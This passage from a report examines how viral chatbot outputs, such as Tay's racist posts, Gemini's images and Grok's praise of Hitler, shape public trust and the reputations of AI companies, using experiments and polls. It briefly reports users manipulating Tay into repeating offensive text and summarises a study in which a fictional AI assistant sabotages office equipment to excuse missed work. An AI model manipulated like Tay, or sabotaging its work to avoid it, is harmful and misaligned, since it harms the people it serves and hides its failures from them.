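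In later work, the effect looks smaller but better supported. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered replication of the original study with 849,266 messages and found an increase of 15% per word. They then pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and found an increase of 12% (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%). Two of the four authors had also worked on the 2017 study. This much data makes a coincidence less likely but can't show that the words themselves make people share a message.

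Naming a political opponent seems to matter more for sharing than emotional wording. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, studied 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted references to the other party, including its politicians' names and terms such as "leftist". Each reference was associated with 67% higher odds of sharing (41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress), compared with 10% for each moral-emotional word. References to the poster's own party made no reliable difference.

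These results are also correlations, and most of the posts date from 2016 to 2020, when American politics was unusually polarised. The word lists included politicians and party labels but not technology companies or their founders, so the study is more relevant to a screenshot about Trump and Biden than to one about Google, unless the person sharing it blames the left or the right.

Experiments with headlines provide better evidence of cause. The website Upworthy routinely showed different visitors different headlines for the same story and recorded which ones they clicked. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word increased the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word reduced it by 1.0%. The average click rate was only 1.39%, so one more negative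 word would add about 32 clicks for every 100,000 times the headline appeared, a difference that an editor choosing between headlines might notice.

Matias (2024), who helped publish Upworthy's tests, reported that a likely technical fault had spoiled the random assignment in 22% of them. Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical results when they left those tests out.

Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, used the same archive to test language about groups. Negativity about an opposing group raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the readers' own group. This randomised evidence supports the finding about political opponents, although the study measured clicks on headlines rather than shares of posts.

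None of these studies measured whether people post a chatbot's answer in the first place, which could easily matter more than the wording. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers about politics, of which 1,000 are badly slanted. Users post half of the slanted answers, because they are shocking, and one in 1,000 of the rest. The posted answers would then include 500 slanted ones and 99 ordinary ones, making 83% of them slanted, compared with 1% of all answers. If each slanted post then gets 67% more views than an ordinary one, the slanted share of what people see rises only from 83% to 89%, so most of the distortion in this example comes from the decision to post. The numbers are invented, but dull answers must be far less likely to be posted than outrageous ones.

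### From a private chat to a label

Readers need several facts to judge a viral answer properly, and most of those facts don't reach the public. For example, a user might tell a chatbot to act as a cruel comedian and then ask for jokes about a Republican senator and a Democratic one. The first four attempts produce mild jokes about both. On the fifth, the chatbot writes a vicious joke about the Republican and refuses to write one about the Democrat.

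During the private conversation, the user knows about the comedian, the four mild attempts and probably which version of the chatbot is answering. Even the user normally can't see the system prompt, which is one possible cause of the chatbot's answer.

The screenshot shows only the last exchange. It leaves out the instruction to be cruel, the earlier attempts, and often the date and model version. With Tay, some of the missing information was available to people who knew where to look. Neff and Nagy cite a report that users of the message boards 4chan and 8chan shared screenshots of their private conversations with the bot, along with the trick for making it repeat their words. Anyone who saw only a screenshot could not tell whether Tay had repeated a phrase or composed it.

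People who repost the screenshot add captions, and the original user is no longer there to answer questions. Zoe Quinn, a game designer whom Tay insulted, posted a screenshot of the insult and called it "the problem with content neutral algorithms". She was blaming the design, but someone else could have posted the same picture and blamed the people who had taught Tay to talk that way.

According to PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study*, people also treat the number of likes and shares on a post as a sign of what they should worry about. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) found that people overestimated how outraged individual users were and, as a result, how outraged and hostile whole groups were. The error was larger among people who spent more time learning about politics on social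 media. Someone scrolling through angry reposts of the senator joke could overestimate both how often the chatbot writes such jokes and how many people are furious about it.

A reporter can recover some of what the screenshot left out by repeating the request, as AllSides and Fox Business did with the Trump poem, or by asking the company for an explanation. But the reporter seldom learns how many attempts the first user made, and the company may have changed the model in the meantime.

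Ordinary answers rarely make news by themselves. A journalist whose story appeared on Public Radio Tulsa (2016) had messaged the chatbot Tay before hearing about its racist posts, and found the conversation pointless. One of Tay's replies was a question about whether "Gluten Free" was a human religion. The exchange was worth reporting only because the bot later praised Hitler.

People eventually reduce the story to a label, such as "the woke chatbot" or "the racist chatbot". The label leaves out the date and the original subject, such as senators, so people can apply it to later versions of the model and to other subjects. They can also repeat it without having seen the answer. Gemini's label came from its pictures, but people applied it to the whole product.

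### What people thought Tay was an example of

An exemplar has to be an example of something. Gibson and Zillmann's article labeled its cases as carjackings, but a screenshot of an AI model's output has no such label, so people who see the same output can draw conclusions about quite different things.

Neff and Nagy studied what people concluded about Tay without being asked. They searched for tweets posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016 with one of three hashtags about the bot, and selected 1,000 tweets from different users that commented on what Tay did or what it was like. They read these for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their separate impressions to look for blind spots.

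Users who saw Tay as a victim described it as naive. They thought it had copied the people around it, so they took its posts as examples of how people behave. One asked why Microsoft should apologise when the bot "just held up a mirror" to what people find engaging or funny. Others blamed millennials or Twitter, or compared Tay to Donald Trump and treated both as reflections of American politics.

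People who saw Tay as a threat mentioned Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and Ultron, a murderous robot from Marvel's comics and films. Some suggested that Tay was part of a conspiracy to manipulate users, or that it wanted to learn human weaknesses to control society. People who saw Tay this way treated its posts as examples of what AI in general would do.

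Both groups could easily blame Tay's behavior on the strangers everybody could see teaching it, rather than on Microsoft's values. When ChatGPT refuses a request, the user sees no outsiders who could have caused the refusal.

XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China, was also a good counterexample to the idea that Tay showed what chatbots are like. Microsoft had built Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, which by then had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations. Neff and Nagy note that XiaoIce worked much better on China's less public social networks. At least as evidence about the technology, those mostly harmless conversations should count for more than Tay's sixteen bad hours. But few Americans had used XiaoIce, and its success gave them no shocking posts to remember.

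The study can't show how common either view was. Neff and Nagy did not report how many tweets fell under each theme, and people who tweet about a chatbot with a hashtag are not a representative sample of the public. They also did not measure anyone's opinion before Tay appeared, so some of the users who mentioned Skynet may have feared AI for years and simply used Tay as an example.

### How far the findings apply to chatbots

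None of the experiments above showed people a chatbot's output. Exemplification researchers have mostly studied news about crime, health and politics, so applying their results to AI incidents is an inference. Chatbot incidents differ from crimes such as carjackings in ways that could make a single example either more or less misleading.

Carjackings are mostly separate crimes by different people, so we can learn very little from a fatal one about how the next will end. A chatbot's answers all come from the same model, often under the same system prompt, so we can learn more from one answer about the next, especially when another user makes the same request, as happened with the Trump poem.

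Personal experience may also protect people from a misleading example. Few readers of the carjacking article are likely to have been carjacked, but many people who see a viral output have had hundreds of uneventful conversations with a chatbot themselves. Zillmann's theory covers incidents that people experience directly as well as those they hear about, so these conversations should also affect their beliefs. But the theory also predicts that people remember emotional incidents longest, and routine help with a cover letter rarely provokes emotion. People who rarely use chatbots have little besides the viral examples to judge by.

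The experiments also provide no evidence on whether an example changes beliefs about intention. Gibson and Zillmann asked how serious carjacking was and how often it led to injury, but critics of Google and xAI also made claims about what the companies intended.

The studies of sharing counted words in the text of each post, so they would miss a chatbot's answer in a screenshot and count only the caption. Their findings apply most directly to captions, where people usually say what the answer is supposed to prove.

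## Whether people generalise from one AI's failure to others

Some people took Tay's posts as a sign of what AI in general would do. If people often reason this way, Gemini's pictures could make them doubt the neutrality of ChatGPT or Claude, which other companies make. Researchers have tested in experiments whether people generalise more from an AI's failure than from a person's. They have mostly studied mistakes and misconduct, so their results may not apply directly to political lean.

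### Losing trust in the system that failed

Early research, reviewed in *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), looked at how people react to the algorithm that made the mistake. When people know nothing about an adviser's record, they are about equally willing to rely on an algorithm and on a person. After they see the adviser make mistakes, their reliance falls further if the adviser is an algorithm, unless it can learn. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. It can leave people worse off, because some reject an imperfect algorithm even when the human alternative does worse.

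Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to measure the loss of trust. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a stated confidence. They judged whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. After ten normal answers, one group saw five wrong answers stated with high confidence. That group then bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that saw only normal answers, and its bets had not recovered by the end.

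When the researchers used one wrong answer instead of five, the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. A viral output is also a single answer, but praise for Hitler is much more memorable than a mistake about an invented fact. The sessions lasted less than seven minutes on average, so the game can't show how people feel about a system a month later.

Evidence from ordinary use is more reassuring for companies. In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 failures from voice assistant users, interviewed 12 users and ran a survey. After a failure, users often stopped using the assistant for that task for a short time, then went back to it. Simple tasks such as playing music helped rebuild their trust. But these users had an assistant at home and a practical reason to try it again, unlike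 someone who has only read about Grok.

People carry some of their opinion of an AI from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks. If a participant's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher.

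Something similar may have happened with Gemini, when people labelled the whole product because of its pictures. If opinions about bias carried over at the same rate, someone whose confidence in Gemini's pictures fell by 50 points would start out 15 to 20 points less confident in its written answers. Biswas and colleagues also found that within each task, people changed their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. A long run of balanced answers might therefore repair a bad first impression more slowly than it should.

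### From one algorithm to another

Longoni and colleagues studied what people infer about one AI system after another one fails. They ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. All were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data.

One study used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 it used an algorithm to recalculate her hours, which cut them to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read an article about this. The other half read the same article with "a person" in place of "an algorithm". Participants then rated how likely an algorithm (or, for the second group, a person) working for the state of Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong too, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84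 for the person.

The other studies repeated this comparison with different benefits and different kinds of participants. The table gives the average rating of how likely the second algorithm or person was to fail.

| Story | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, Arkansas | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300, matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
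| False accusations of benefit fraud | 202 with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits, new sample | 403, shared with the next row | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, after a note that the algorithms (or people) differ | | 4.64 | 4.45 |

Longoni and colleagues call this pattern algorithmic transference. The effect is consistent but modest. In the Arkansas study, a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the human version about 60% of the time. The ratings for people were also above the middle of the scale, so participants expected the second person to fail too, but less strongly.

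The researchers think this happens because algorithms seem alike to people. People tend to see members of their own group as varied and members of other groups as similar, and they do not count algorithms as part of their group. In the study with 502 participants, people rated how similar the algorithms (or the people) doing this work in different states were likely to be. The average rating was 5.60 out of 7 for algorithms and 4.46 for people. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. Participants who did well on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms showed the same gap as those who did badly.

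If perceived similarity is the cause, telling people that the algorithms differ should shrink the effect. The researchers told some participants that each state used different contractors, that the algorithms had very little in common and that it would be hard to put them in one group. This reduced the gap between algorithm and person from 0.89 points to 0.19, which was no longer statistically significant. The result is good evidence that the assumption of similarity matters, but weaker evidence that a company could remove that assumption in practice, because the researchers came close to telling participants what to conclude.

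The gap also depended on how uncomfortable people were with technology. It was statistically clear only among those who scored above 3.17 out of 5 on a measure of this discomfort (the average score was 3.41).

In another study, participants read that Michigan's algorithm had got most disability payments wrong, and then rated a system in Ohio. An Ohio algorithm working alone was rated 5.39. When the algorithm would only make a first calculation and an official would make the final decision, the rating was 4.30, about the same as the 4.60 that a separate group gave a person after reading about a person's failure. Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight eliminates algorithmic transference. But because the Ohio official would make the final decision, participants may have been rating the official rather than the algorithm.

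Everyone in these studies read about a failure, so the results could also mean that participants think algorithms are worse at handling benefits whether or not one has just failed. The note about differences counts against this explanation, because a general distrust of algorithms should have persisted despite it. But general distrust does seem to explain much of what people said they would do. In three of the studies, participants were less willing to apply for public services if an algorithm would handle their case. The expectation that it would make mistakes accounted for only 24% to 30% of that reluctance, so most of it had some other source.

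*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports four new experiments in which people again generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. The paper offers a different explanation, which is that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. Each of the two explanations may account for part of the inference. A belief that AI can't learn explains why people expect the same system to fail again, but to expect the failure in a different system, they must also think the systems are alike.

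*One Bad Apple* (2024) extends the question to algorithms that do unrelated jobs. As Biswas and colleagues summarise it, people who had seen one algorithm perform badly became less willing to use others, apparently because they lost faith in what people and AI could achieve together.

### From one wrongdoer to the whole group

People who accuse a chatbot of bias often think something worse has happened than a mistake like a wrong benefits calculation. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested reactions to deliberate harm. They studied moral spillover, the spread of a moral judgment from one individual to the group that individual belongs to.

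Participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a person, in an office with an important deadline. The assistant downloaded malicious software onto company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its co-workers, and many got into trouble for poor performance. In a neutral version, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and everyone carried on working. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and its group in general, were to do various immoral things, such as disobeying orders by breaking the law.

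The first experiment had 720 participants, who rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants. The second had 684 participants. Its assistant was named Ezal, and the groups were AIs in general and humans in general. The table shows how likely participants thought each group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers mean more likely.

| Group | After the neutral story | After the harmful story |
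|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first experiment, blame spread to both chatbot and human assistants. It spread somewhat further among the chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, people thought worse of AIs in general because of one bad AI, but one bad human did not detectably change their opinion of humanity.

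Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, which may be too strong. Participants had known many people, so they learned little about humans in general from one person's sabotage at work. Most had much less experience of AI, so a single story reasonably changed their opinion more. Even after the harmful story, they thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally. The second experiment also gave the assistant a name, widened the groups and had participants rate both groups. Any of these changes might have stopped participants from generalising from one human to others.

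Roughly 18% of the people recruited for each experiment were excluded, mostly because they could not correctly say whether the assistant was an AI or a human. The description of an AI that sabotages its office to avoid work evidently confused some readers.

### Who gets the blame

Other experiments seem to point the opposite way. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that people are more forgiving of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when an employee did.

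In one study, people read about an investment company that had lost its customers' money. Those who read that a computer program was responsible gave the company an average rating of 4.55, and those who read that a manager was responsible gave it 3.63. When the story contained no error, ratings did not differ significantly between a company that relied on algorithms and one that relied on staff.

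Another study is closer to an AI incident, because the harm was an offensive message. An invented electronics retailer, Qualtronics, raised money for the World Health Organization during the Covid-19 pandemic with an advertisement that urged people to "Destroy the Chinese Virus". Some participants read that algorithms had designed the advertisement and others that managers had. In both versions the company apologised and changed the slogan, and participants could then donate some of the $1.50 they earned for taking part. They gave an average of 20.7 cents when algorithms were responsible and 7.8 cents when managers were. The study had only 157 participants and the donations varied widely, so the true difference could be much smaller.

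Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi explain this by suggesting that people think an algorithm has less of a mind than a person does. People see it as less able to intend and to act, so they hold it less responsible, and they also blame the brand somewhat less.

Most of this is compatible with the research on generalising, because the researchers asked different questions. Longoni and colleagues asked whether people expect the failure to happen again elsewhere, while Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi asked, in effect, how badly people think of the organisation where it happened. People may judge a failure leniently and still expect other AIs to repeat it. Manoli and colleagues found both reactions in one experiment. After the harmful story, participants judged the AI called Ezal slightly less harshly than the human called Ezal (5.17 against 5.58), yet only the AI's behaviour damaged the reputation of its group.

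Longoni and colleagues also had 200 people read about a failure in a police department's work to prevent child abuse. Their trust in a different department, in Rhode Island, averaged 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm for this work and 4.02 if it used a person. This is harder to reconcile with the results in which people judged an organisation more favourably for using an algorithm, but the Rhode Island department had not failed yet, so there was nothing to forgive. How many mistakes people expected again explained only about a quarter of the gap, which suggests that they mainly disliked the idea of an algorithm doing this job.

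The two lines of research also lead to conflicting advice about supervision. Longoni and colleagues recommend telling the public that humans oversee an algorithm. *When Algorithms Go Bad*, a summary for managers by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, advises companies to publicise technological supervision, because consumers react less negatively to it after a failure. *Sorry, Siri*, by Brooks, quotes Srinivasan's view that it may be wiser not to publicise human supervisors. Both recommendations could be right, because a human supervisor makes another failure seem less likely but also gives the public someone to blame if one happens.

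Companies that make chatbots may get less of this leniency than the retailer did. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that people reacted more harshly when the algorithm had human characteristics, learned from data, did a task that was a matter of opinion, or interacted with people. A chatbot discussing politics meets all four conditions. Brooks reports that Srinivasan cited Tay as an example of the risk a company takes when it gives a program a name and a personality. But Tay does not fit the prediction very well, because news coverage blamed Twitter users more often than Microsoft. None of the experiments included outsiders who had visibly taught the algorithm to misbehave.

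### Applying the results to political bias

People can generalise from an AI's failure only if they think it failed. Longoni and colleagues studied cases with a correct answer, such as the amount of a benefit, so their experiments don't show what happens when it is unclear whether the system was wrong, as it often is with political bias. Someone who thought ChatGPT's refusal to write the Trump poem was biased might have begun to suspect every chatbot, but someone who thought the refusal was right had no failure to generalise from. The experiments are a better guide to how people react to outputs that nearly everyone condemns, such as Grok's praise of Hitler.

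Bias also has a direction, unlike most errors in calculating benefits. People who saw Gemini's pictures might conclude that other chatbots lean left too, or only that AI companies put their politics into their products. In the first case, they would expect Grok to lean left. In the second, they could expect it to lean right, and the Hitler posts would then confirm what they had learned from Gemini. None of these experiments collected ratings that could distinguish between the two conclusions.

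Participants in the benefits studies knew nothing about either state's algorithm, so they could easily assume the two were alike. Chatbots, by contrast, have names, famous owners and competing reputations. Musk markets Grok as the alternative to "woke" AI, which tells the public much the same thing as the note that removed the effect for benefits algorithms. Anyone who accepts his description has little reason to think less of Grok because of Gemini's pictures. People who don't follow AI may know only that all of these products are chatbots, so the experimental findings probably apply better to them than to people who do.

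Whether it is reasonable to generalise from one AI's failure depends on its cause. Companies train their models on similar web text, so a lean in one model is some evidence of a lean in another. But Google's step for rewriting picture requests and xAI's instructions to Grok are little evidence about other companies' models.

Beliefs about the cause may matter just as much. In a study of scandals, Longoni and colleagues told 299 people that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits, then asked how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to do the same. The average rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Participants mostly assumed that people, not algorithms, had made the decisions behind the brand's failure.

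If this holds for chatbots, people who think Google's staff deliberately produced the pictures see them as a human failure, and should blame Google more and other companies less. Those who accept that the software went wrong should blame Google less but be more suspicious of other companies' AI. Google's explanation could then have helped Google and hurt its competitors. Critics who think the whole industry shares Google's politics would be an exception, since they could blame Google's staff and still expect the same from OpenAI's.

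Accusations of deliberate bias may be especially damaging. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, lists five ways consumers react to AI failures. One is to lose trust in other AI systems after a single failure, which fits the experimental results. Another is outrage when they learn that a company programmed a system to favour some groups over others. Many critics believed that Google had done this with Gemini, and if De Freitas is right, they were unlikely to give it the leniency that Qualtronics received.

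The closest evidence on political bias in a named product comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that warnings only about ChatGPT slightly reduced trust in chatbots in general. Suspicion of bias therefore seems to spread at least a little beyond the product, but the researchers did not ask about particular competitors.

A more direct test would show people a real incident, such as Gemini's pictures, and have them rate the neutrality of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. A second group would rate the same three without seeing the pictures, so that the researchers could measure how far each rating fell. The researchers would also need to ask again some weeks later to see whether any drop lasted, because Longoni and colleagues and Manoli and colleagues both took their ratings straight after people had read the story.

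## Whether incidents leave a lasting mark on reputation

Polling companies ask about real brands for years, so their figures could show whether a loss of trust lasts, which the experiments could not. But they usually ask about trust or reputation in general, not neutrality, and their scores reflect everything a company does, including its chatbot's answers, its advertising and its owner's politics.

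### How a tracking poll works

Morning Consult, an American polling company, surveys people every day about thousands of brands. According to *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), respondents say whether they trust a brand to do the right thing "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", or that they have no opinion. Net trust is the share who trust the brand minus the share who distrust it. In March and April 2026, 38% of American adults trusted Google's Gemini at least somewhat and 15% distrusted it, for a net trust of 23.

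The other 47% had no opinion. When people like them form one, net trust can change even if everyone else keeps the opinion they had. For example, if ten in every 100 adults form an opinion of Gemini for the first time, eight of them favourable and two unfavourable, Gemini's net trust rises by six points.

The score also varies by chance. Morning Consult asks between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand. Sampling error alone could make two monthly readings for Gemini differ by about seven points with 700 respondents a month, or by a little under three with 5,000.

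Opinion of the whole industry shifts too. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands rose to about 12 in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news of layoffs, deepfakes and chatbots harming people's mental health. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported a faster swing, with AI's net favourability rising from −9 to +1 in the month to early October 2026. A pollster who had asked about only one company that month might have credited the improvement to that company's recent actions.

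To isolate the effect of one incident, a pollster would need results from shortly before and after it, and results for similar brands that the incident did not affect. Published polls seldom provide both.

### Gemini up, xAI down

Laughlin compares American opinion in April 2025 and April 2026. Gemini gained the most of the ten brands, and xAI lost the most.

| Brand | Change in net trust over the year (points) | Adults with no opinion, March and April 2026 |
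|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +6.0 | 47% |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | 73% |
| Apple Intelligence | +1.2 | – |
| Microsoft Copilot | −0.6 | 47% |
| DeepSeek | −1.5 | 68% |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | 44% |
| Character.AI | −2.5 | 64% |
| Meta AI | −5.0 | 32% |
| Perplexity | −5.4 | 68% |
| xAI | −5.5 | 80% |

We can't tell from this comparison whether Google's incident did lasting harm, because Gemini generated its images of Black Nazi soldiers 14 months before the comparison begins. The figures show that Gemini was gaining trust by then, but not how much it had lost in 2024, if any. The year does cover the incidents involving xAI's Grok, including its replies about "white genocide", its praise of Hitler and, around the start of 2026, a scandal over sexualised images it made of real people. With a single yearly figure, we can't tell how much of Grok's loss of trust came from each incident.

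It is also uncertain whether the incidents caused the loss. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and has had no output as notorious as Grok's, lost almost exactly as much. The same loss means more for xAI, because fewer people have an opinion of it. In spring 2026, about 9% of adults trusted xAI and 11% distrusted it. If the share with an opinion was the same a year earlier, the proportion of those people who trusted xAI fell from about 59% to 45%. For Perplexity, the same calculation gives a smaller fall, from 71% to 63%.

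Four in five Americans had no opinion of xAI, even after those incidents. Morning Consult asked about the company and not the chatbot, so some of them may dislike Grok without knowing that xAI makes it. Still, much of the public can miss an incident that people who follow AI consider infamous.

Gemini's net trust rose in all 15 countries for which Laughlin reports a change, by as much as 31.2 points in Vietnam and 29.3 in Brazil, and the American gain ranked tenth. A better or more widely available product would explain such a widespread rise more easily than Americans forgiving Google would. ChatGPT's net trust fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia, so people there may have become warier of AI. That wariness, rather than a lasting effect of the 2024 incident, could explain why Gemini's American gain was modest.

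### Two weeks after the pictures

The Harris Poll and the news site Axios rank the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies each year. The 2024 ratings ran from 6 to 18 March, starting 13 days after Google stopped Gemini from drawing people (Axios, 2024). Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reported a score of 77.6 for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and 77.5 for Microsoft. In 2023, Google ranked 35th, while Microsoft was in the top 20 with a score of 79.7 (Axios, 2023). Google had therefore caught up with Microsoft, which had no such scandal that winter.

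This rules out a collapse in Google's reputation, but not a small or brief dip. Only about 325 people rated each company, and those who rated Alphabet were also judging its search engine, maps and email. OpenAI did much worse, falling 5.8 points, but Axios mentioned the boardroom fight over Sam Altman rather than anything ChatGPT had written.

Investors reacted more sharply than the public did. In the days after the pause, Alphabet's shares fell 5.4%, while the S&P 500 index fell 0.3%. The company lost $96.9 billion in market value, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. A share price reflects expected earnings, which investors can worry about for reasons other than bias, although many people cite this figure as the price of bias.

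Investors may not have been punishing bias, since Alphabet had lost about as much a year earlier over a mistake with no political content. Bove (2023) reported in *A robot's $100 billion error* that the shares fell sharply after Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, made a factual error in its first advertisement. In both cases investors may have feared that Google was falling behind in AI.

Share prices also move for unrelated reasons. Economists account for this with event studies, which compare a share's movement after an event with the movement they would otherwise have expected. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) did this for cyber incidents at listed companies. The average effect looked highly significant, but it was not significant once the researchers corrected their estimate of the error. Since even an average over many incidents can depend on how the error is estimated,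 a fall in one company's share price in the week of an incident is weak evidence that the incident caused it.

Usage figures are reassuring for Google, but they come from much later. Gemini's share of the American market among the seven leading chatbot apps rose from 13% in August 2025 to 25% in February 2026, according to figures from the research firm Apptopia in Digiday's *In graphic detail*. The pictures evidently did not drive people away permanently. But people can use a product without trusting the company behind it, and many Android phones make Gemini easy to access.

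### Why Grok is disliked in Britain

British opinion of Grok is negative. On a scale from −100 to +100, YouGov scores it −22.4 for impression, a measure of general positive or negative feeling, against an average of −1.2 for AI companies. Grok scores −19.6 on quality (average −3.6) and −20.7 on whether people would recommend it (average −2.2). YouGov suggests the cause could be Grok's founder, its controversies or both.

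These scores show that Grok's reputation is poor, but not when it fell, because daily tracking of AI brands in Britain began only in mid-February 2026 (YouGov, 2026), seven months after Grok praised Hitler. The scandal over sexualised images was only weeks old by then, so it may account for more of Grok's score than the Hitler posts do. The images also harmed identifiable people, which anyone could object to regardless of their politics.

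Elon Musk's fame probably explains a good part of Grok's low standing. His social network, X, came second to last in the 2024 Harris ranking, a year before Grok's worst posts. Tesla, although it makes cars, also fell from eighth place in 2021 to 95th in 2025, and Fortune (2025) linked the decline to Musk's move into partisan politics. But his fame explains the fall in xAI's score less well. Day's *WHAT THE DATA SAY* reports that Tesla regained 5.9 points in the 2026 ranking, while Americans' trust in xAI was falling. If opinion of Musk drove both companies' scores, they should have moved in the same direction, although the two polls ask different questions.

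Repeated embarrassment can't be the whole explanation either, because Gemini also had embarrassing incidents. *Google scraps its Olympic Gemini ad after viewers revolt* (Webster, 2024) reports that Google withdrew a television advertisement for Gemini from its Olympics coverage in August 2024 after viewers objected to it. Net trust in Gemini in the US still rose from 2025 onwards. The difference may be that people soon forget an irritating advertisement, while Grok's incidents were more serious and kept happening.

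Most people may also simply think Gemini is the better product. Morning Consult's *Google Gemini Brand Advantage in Consumer AI Tools* attributes its advantage to being clear and reliable. Quality is hard to use as an explanation, though, because people also rate the quality of products they have never tried. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a tenth of American adults or fewer use Grok. If use is similarly low in Britain, many of the people who call Grok inaccurate must be relying on what they have heard, and their rating would be a result of its bad reputation rather than a cause.

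Familiarity also matters, at least in America. Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI's Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation* reports a May 2026 survey in which Gemini had a reputation score of 61.2 and Grok 45.5. Canva's AI design tool, which is relatively uncontroversial, scored 45.7, so Grok's reputation looks like that of any little-used product. The survey had only 302 participants, though, and about a quarter of them had heard of Grok. Obscurity explains the British score of −22.4 poorly, because people with no opinion don't lower a net score that far.

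The share of British AI users who preferred Gemini rose from 7.0% in March 2026 to 11.4% in July, during a large marketing campaign. The campaign may have helped, but YouGov does not claim that it caused the rise. The March figure could be based on little more than 100 people, too few to be sure that the share rose at all.

### How long the damage lasts

Companies outside AI have often recovered from political controversies. Axios' *Corporate cancellation might not be permanent* (2024) reported minimal declines for Target and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev after their culture-war disputes, and an early recovery for Disney. UnitedHealth, Tesla and Southwest Airlines, which had all faced a backlash, made the largest gains in the 2026 ranking. Some recovery would happen anyway, because a company with an unusually bad score one year tends to have a less extreme one the next.

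Tesla's case suggests that reputational damage lasts when the public keeps getting reminders of what caused it. The company's reputation rank fell 50 places in a single year after Musk bought Twitter, and it was lower still two years later. Musk kept making political news throughout, so people who might have forgotten one episode soon heard about another. Google gave the public fewer reminders of Gemini's pictures.

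### How the parties changed places

A chatbot's answers do not seem to drive its maker's reputation. Republicans rate OpenAI more highly than Democrats do, even though its models had the strongest left lean in most of the comparisons that cover several companies. The gap was 12 points in the Harris ranking of May 2026, up from one point in 2024, according to Axios.

Other polls found the same change across the industry. Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties had hardly differed. In Morning Consult's tracking, Democrats' average net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18.

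The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the change to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. It does not list slanted answers as a reason. Nobody ran an experiment to test these explanations, so they are the pollster's interpretations, but they fit the direction of the change far better than the models' outputs do.

Harris changed its scoring model in 2026, dropping attributes such as values and innovation, and adding relevance. Axios (2026) reports that this changed companies' scores by only 0.1 points on average, but the average could hide larger effects within each party. More importantly, Harris did not ask whether ChatGPT was neutral. A Republican could think that ChatGPT leans left and still admire OpenAI as a successful American company.

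### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

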